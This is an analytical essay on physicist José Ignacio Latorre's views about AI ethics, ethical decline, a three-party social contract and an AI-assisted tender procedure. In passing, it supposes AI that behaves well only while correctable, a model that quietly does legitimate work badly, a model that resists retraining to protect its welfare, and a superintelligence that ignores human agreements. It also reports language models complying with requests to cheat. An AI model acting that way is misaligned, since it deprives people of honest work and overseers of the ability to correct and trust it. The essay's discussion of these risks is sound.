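Video Highlight's summary suggests that he has since become more open to machine consciousness. In the talk, he compared it to the awareness that people see in their pets, and considered whether it could emerge from a sufficiently complex system. He also argued that people who love animals and objects could reasonably befriend an AI that understood them deeply. He told Palomo that Constanza, the AI agent he converses with in his latest book, had drawn an impressive amount of feedback, and that a great many lonely people talk to their devices.

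Latorre is right that people will form such attachments, but they are little evidence of what the machine is like. In the 1960s people confided in ELIZA, a program by the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum that mostly turned their own sentences back into questions. Judging machines by their behaviour also creates a problem for his account of ethics. Before the Singularity, a machine that valued people could behave identically to one that acted kindly only while people could still correct it. By the time their behaviour differed, it would be too late to fix the second one.

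### Written principles in 2026

Developers are already writing the first ethics for machines. Anthropic publishes what it calls a constitution for its Claude models, and OpenAI publishes a Model Spec. In the Model Spec, OpenAI broadly asks its models to serve people's intentions within limits it sets, to be honest and to avoid causing harm. This is close to Latorre's 2025 call, reported by The Quantum Insider, for superintelligent systems designed around human agency, trust and intent. But OpenAI chose the values itself, so the Model Spec is not the public agreement that he thinks is missing.

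Written principles also do not fully determine what a model does. Suppose a model trained to avoid harm came to doubt a task its developers considered legitimate, and did the work badly without telling them. This would fall well short of Latorre's second stage, because the model would not have rewritten its own ethics and its developers could still retrain it. But its moral views would already be affecting its work in ways the developers never intended.

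### A link or a legacy

Latorre ends the 2025 essay by asking what meaning the human species has. Perhaps, he writes, we are "a mere link in the history of the Earth" (in translation), a stage that evolution needed to pass intelligence on to beings without biological bodies. Or perhaps we have built ultra-intelligent machines to help us understand the universe. He leaves the question open. Both could be true, since machines built as helpers could outlast us. Evolution has no goal, so even if machines do replace us, it would not follow that this was our purpose.

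In the cover text of the 2019 book, the publisher writes that it is our responsibility to leave the machines "a good legacy: the human" (in translation). This fits Latorre's wish to give machines an ethics while people still can, but he presumably does not want them to copy people as they are. In the first chapter, he writes that humans have used every technological advance against their own species. People would therefore have to agree on which parts of human behaviour to pass on, which would be difficult because they disagree even about a single case like the bank robber.

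## The risks and opportunities he sees, and the social contract he proposes

Latorre fears that people will forget how to make moral choices. He calls this ethical decline, and the headline of Palomo's interview with him describes it as the great danger of AI. If people do forget, they won't be able to give machines a sound ethics.

### Machines that are strong, calculate and decide

In the *Telos* essay, Latorre bases the warning on three kinds of machine. Strong machines took people to the Moon, but people stopped climbing stairs and walking long distances, and now they pay to go to the gym. Next came machines that calculate. People believe whatever results they get from these machines, can no longer divide, and would not know how to go back to pencil and paper if a program failed. AI is a machine that decides. Deciding means choosing between options, "between good and evil" (in translation),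 so he says people who leave decisions to AI will weaken morally too, and will blame the AI when a decision turns out to be wrong.

Two past cases are weak evidence for a prediction, and only one of them is well supported. Timothy Church and colleagues (2011) estimated in *Trends over 5 Decades in U.S. Occupation-Related Physical Activity* that Americans burned over 100 fewer calories a day at work than in 1960. But Aimee Ellington (2003) pooled 54 studies of schoolchildren in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Calculators on Students' Achievement* and found that calculators did not hinder their mathematical skills. Adults who never practise division may well get worse at it, but schools kept teaching it, and that seems to have been enough to preserve the skill in children.

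Latorre's first chapter contains a counterexample to this pattern. He counts a very short-sighted person with glasses as an augmented human, and glasses don't weaken the eyes. The wearer still does the seeing, whereas a passenger in a lift does no climbing. So the pattern holds at most for machines that replace an activity people need to practise. An AI that chose for people would replace such an activity, as the lift does, while one that pointed out consequences they had overlooked might be more like the glasses.

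It also doesn't follow that people who delegate decisions will decline morally. A navigation app chooses between two roads, and people could hand over thousands of such choices without harming their conscience. Their ethics would decline only if they handed over decisions about how to treat others, such as whom to hire or which patient to see first.

Some of the best evidence that experts lose skills to AI comes from four endoscopy centres in Poland that introduced an AI to mark possible growths on the screen during colonoscopies. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compares examinations that experienced doctors carried out without the AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before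 and 22.4% of 648 after, a drop of about a fifth. The study did not assign patients at random, so differences between the two groups of patients may explain some of the drop. It also measured a visual skill rather than a moral one.

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) addresses morality more directly, in 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants. In one task, people reported the results of die rolls and earned more for higher numbers. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, compared with about 75% when they had to give a machine explicit rules for what to report, and about 15% when they only had to set a dial somewhere between accuracy and profit. Other people asked to do the reporting usually refused to cheat outright, while the language models of the time usually complied.

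These results support Latorre's remark about blame more than his prediction of decline. The dial let participants profit from a lie without having to tell it, but they had not lost the ability to be honest. To show decline, researchers would have to follow people who had delegated moral choices for years and then test how well they chose without the machine, as the Polish team did with adenomas. Until someone does that, ethical decline is a plausible guess, and the more immediate danger is that delegation makes it easier to do wrong.

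### The lesson of the bomb

In the first chapter of his 2019 book, Latorre places the moral responsibility for Hiroshima on the scientists who conceived the bomb, the people who gave the order and the pilot, and none of it on the bomb. He later worried that people would judge responsibility differently once the machine could choose.

Latorre bases his account of how the physicists lost control of the atomic bomb on an interview with Roy Glauber, a Nobel laureate whom he describes as the last living scientist from the Manhattan Project's theoretical division. According to TICEC's *Ethics for Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a speaker's biography from a conference in Ecuador, Latorre also produced a documentary about the project's "last voice", a description that fits Glauber. Latorre thinks most of the physicists were so eager to show what they could do that they gave little thought to the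 harm. Some, such as Hans Bethe and Victor Weisskopf, later worked as hard to prevent the bomb's use as they had to build it.

Latorre's claim that the scientists had no say in the final decision to use the atomic bomb is misleading. They did not make the decision, but a panel of four physicists, including the laboratory's director, Robert Oppenheimer, advised the government in June 1945. The panel reported that it could propose no demonstration likely to end the war and saw no acceptable alternative to military use. Leaving a dangerous technology with the people who understand it best therefore does not guarantee that they will use it well.

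AI companies have more control over their inventions than the physicists had. They usually run their models on computers they own or rent, so they can withdraw a model that causes harm. They give up that control if they publish a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, because anyone can then copy and alter the model.

### Power, manipulation and work

A company that keeps its models to itself creates a different danger. Latorre warns in the *Telos* essay that corporations could join with authoritarian governments to seize the power of general AI, and might then appeal to a religion as moral cover for their actions. He also expects a repeat of the Industrial Revolution, which he thinks harmed many people because economic success came before their welfare. *Engels' Pause* (2009), by the economic historian Robert Allen, supports his view of that period. Allen calculates that output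 per worker in Britain rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. Wages caught up later, but many people who lived through the change never benefited.

He also worries about manipulation. In his 2026 talk, as Video Highlight summarizes it, he called for regulation to protect children from misleading teaching and old people from malicious attacks, and said that without it a few would get rich while everyone else lived worse. Part of this is already law in the EU, where since February 2025 the AI Act has banned systems that cause significant harm by manipulating people or exploiting weaknesses due to age. The ban will be much harder to enforce against a fraudster running a downloaded model at home than against a company.

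Latorre expects AI to eliminate jobs that seemed safe from technology, until work becomes a privilege for some. He proposes taxing machines and giving everyone a universal basic income, a regular payment with no conditions. He writes of basic income, "I see no other way" (in translation).

He does not say how much it would cost. Spain has about 40 million adults, so €600 a month for each would come to €288 billion a year. That is about 18% of the country's output in 2024, and roughly half of what the state collected that year in taxes and social contributions. Some of the money could come from benefits that the payment replaced. If AI doubled the country's output, the same payment would take 9% of it, so a basic income would become affordable in the kind of economy Latorre predicts.

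The harder problem is collecting the tax. Factory robots are easy to count, but the number of running copies of a program can go from one to ten thousand within hours. Taxing profits would avoid the counting, but the companies that profit most from AI may be in another country. The European Parliament considered a robot tax in 2017 and voted it down.

### What people could gain

In the same essay, Latorre also expects benefits from AI: personalized medicine, help for judges and the people who draft laws, and a single intelligent point of contact for all of citizens' dealings with the state. He also expects it to produce new science, as it has begun to do at his centre.

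Medicine has some of the best evidence so far. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to breast screening with or without AI (Hernström et al., 2025). With AI, radiologists found 29% more cancers and had 44% fewer scans to read. But reading fewer scans also means less practice, so a hospital that wants its radiologists to keep their skills may have to set aside some of the saved time for practice.

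Latorre describes companionship more warmly than any other benefit of AI. In his 2025 essay, an artificial voice calls an elderly widow who has no relatives to look after her. Hardly anyone else calls or visits. In his talk, he added that an AI could remember people more fully than other humans do, but he also saw a risk that it would isolate them further.

Both effects seem possible. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang and colleagues (2025) had 981 people talk to a chatbot for four weeks. Those who used it most each day ended up lonelier and spent less time with other people. The researchers did not control how long each person talked, so loneliness may have driven the heavy use. The widow also differs from someone who gives up an evening with friends, because she has hardly any company to lose. She would still be vulnerable, because a voice that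 has learned which subjects she enjoys could also be used to sell her things, and she would have little chance of telling when that was happening.

### A contract with three parties

Latorre thinks new laws will not be enough and that society needs new principles. He goes back to the social contract, the idea that a state is legitimate because its citizens have agreed, or would agree, to live under it. In the *Telos* essay, he contrasts a farmer who ploughs alone with a city dweller who lives among thousands and gives up some freedom in return for the group's protection. He argues that people are now making a second move of this kind, from a society that humans govern to one that a non-human intelligence controls, and that they should renegotiate the terms.

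Latorre combines several thinkers who disagreed. Rousseau argued that citizens together form the sovereign and have a "general will". Montesquieu argued for separating government, legislature and courts, but Thomas Hobbes wanted a single authority with undivided power because he thought nothing less would keep people from fighting. A people who handed everything to a wise AI in return for safety would be following Hobbes, while Rousseau held that they could not give away their sovereignty. Latorre's fear of ethical decline puts him closer to Rousseau.

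The new contract would have nature, humans and AI as its parties. Casa del Libro's synopsis of *A New Social Contract* calls its three dimensions natural, civil and intelligent. Under the natural part, people would treat nature as part of the sovereign and respect its will, without holding back economic activity or keeping poorer countries from building welfare states. The civil part would have to settle what the young owe the old as lives get longer, and how to deal with migration.

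Nature cannot state its will, so somebody has to do it. In 2022 Spain gave legal personality to the Mar Menor, a polluted lagoon on its south-east coast, and let any citizen go to court on the lagoon's behalf. The law gives the lagoon's defenders more power, but people still decide what is good for it. Latorre doubts that humans can reach the international agreement he wants, and writes that they have shown no capacity for such agreements. That is too harsh, since the Montreal Protocol of 1987 led countries to phase out almost all the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer.

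AI is a more difficult party to the contract. Hobbes's contract worked because people were roughly equal. Even the weakest could kill the strongest, so everyone had a reason to make peace. In 1751 David Hume imagined rational creatures living among people but too weak to resist them, and concluded that people should treat them gently but would owe them no justice. If Latorre is right about superintelligence, humans will be in the position of those creatures. A machine that could take what it wanted would not need to bargain, and would keep the contract only if it already cared about people or about keeping its word. The contract could therefore help people govern AI while people are still stronger, but it could not protect them afterwards.

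### Duties and rights for AI

Latorre writes that AI will have duties and rights, that any attempt to ignore this will fail, and that AI will help write the social contract. His latest book, the conversation with Constanza, applies the last point on a small scale. He told Palomo that he introduced the AI agent because explaining seventeenth- and eighteenth-century philosophy to today's readers seemed impossible.

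The essay does not list the rights. They could be legal powers like those of a company, which can own property and be sued without feeling anything. Or they could be protections for the AI's own sake, which make sense only if it has interests that people can harm.

Giving AI duties would be hard to reconcile with Latorre's worry about blame. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most advanced robots "electronic persons", responsible for the damage they cause. Critics, including the roboticist Noel Sharkey, objected that manufacturers could use this status to escape responsibility. Their objection was reasonable, because a robot with no money cannot pay compensation. If the law let people say that the machine was responsible, it would officially approve the excuse Latorre expects them to make.

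Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, called protecting the welfare of models "very dangerous", as TechSpot (2026) reported in *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings*. He said a model that learned in training that its welfare mattered would become very hard to control. His objection is a serious problem for Latorre, who wants people to shape and correct machines while they can. A model with a recognized interest in staying as it is would have a reason to object to retraining.

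But Suleyman's argument is about the consequences of telling models that they matter, so it would not settle whether they do. He also believes that AI is not conscious. If he is wrong, a company could keep its models obedient and still be mistreating them. His views and Latorre's are compatible if AI gets only legal powers that people can revoke, but they conflict if Latorre means that an AI should be able to refuse something its developers want.

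### The sealed opinion

Latorre's most detailed proposal is about public contracts. A government wants a new building and invites companies to bid, on published terms. Latorre would add an AI to the people who choose the winner, after training it under strict supervision to have as little bias as possible. The procedure would then run as follows:

1. The AI gives a reasoned opinion, which the officials keep sealed.
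2. The people on the panel discuss the bids and make their own decision.
3. They open the AI's opinion. If it agrees with theirs, the contract goes ahead as a unanimous decision.
4. If it differs, the people must explain why they disagree, and the dispute goes to a higher body.
5. If the AI was wrong, its developers revise its training. Otherwise its choice prevails.

Latorre expects corruption to disappear gradually, because an official who had taken a bribe would have to justify an odd choice in front of others.

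The seal is a good idea because a panel that has not seen the AI's opinion can't be swayed by it. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, gave 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Even among the very experienced, accuracy fell from 82% when the suggestion was right to under 50% when it was wrong. Panel members also have to judge for themselves, which gives them practice in moral reasoning.

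The last step is the weak one because Latorre does not say who would sit on the higher body or how it would know that the AI had made a mistake. There may be no right answer to check against, since nobody will see the buildings the losing companies would have built.

Suppose there are only two bids, one clearly better, and that the panel picks it 80% of the time and the AI 90%, with independent errors. They will disagree in 26 of every 100 cases, with the AI right in 18 and the panel in 8. If the higher body could always tell who was right, the procedure would choose the better bid 98% of the time. If it could never tell and always sided with the AI, the figure would be 90%, the same as for the AI alone, and the human panel's decision would have no effect. With these numbers, the higher body does better than deferring to the AI only if it settles more than 69% of the disputes correctly.

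Officials would notice this. Since disagreeing with the AI would mean extra work and usually losing, after a few years many would try to guess its answer instead of forming their own. By Latorre's own account that would be ethical decline, and his procedure would have encouraged it. He could reduce the danger by dropping the rule that the AI's answer prevails by default, and by not telling the higher body which argument came from the machine.

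Corruption could also move elsewhere. An official could write a tender's terms to suit one company, or bribe whoever trains the AI. In September 2025, Albania's prime minister put Diella, an AI system, in charge of public tenders and promised that they would be free of corruption. That December, a court ordered house arrest for the head of the state agency that had developed Diella, over allegations of rigging the agency's own tenders.

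### General AI from every university

Whoever trains the AI therefore has great power, and Latorre wants it spread widely. In the future he hopes for, scientists study general AI in the open, every university can produce advanced models, and legislators keep correcting their mistakes. He calls himself naive for hoping so, and brave enough to help. He has a similar view of his own field, quantum computing. On a 2025 podcast, The Quantum Insider reported, he stressed that universities and public laboratories drive real progress, although company announcements get most of the attention.

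In 2026, the strongest public models come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Universities can still build large models, but with far less computation. In September 2025, two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, along with its weights, training code and the recipe for its data. Its larger version has 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network, and learned from 15 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or roughly 6 × 10²⁴ operations in total. The research group Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶, some 80 times as many, for Grok 4, which came out two months earlier. Even Apertus needed a national supercomputer, and most universities have nothing close to one.

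University researchers can more easily download a model than train one. The best downloadable models come from Chinese companies and are some months behind the leading American models. This complicates the choice Latorre presents between open science and corporations allied with authoritarian governments, because a university that wants the most capable open model will probably get it from a company in an authoritarian state. Publishing the weights also falls short of open science if the company withholds the training data and methods, because researchers can then study how the model behaves but cannot reproduce it.

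His hope also conflicts with the lesson he draws from the bomb. If every university could build general AI and publish it, no company or government could monopolize it, but nobody could recall it. That risk might be acceptable for personalized medicine or a single counter for public services. But releasing a system that could improve itself, or help someone make a biological weapon, would mean giving up control of it immediately. A shared public laboratory, like CERN in particle physics, might avoid both dangers by opening its research to every university while keeping the most dangerous weights secure. Latorre has spent much of his career working with data from such laboratories, but he does not propose one in the essay.
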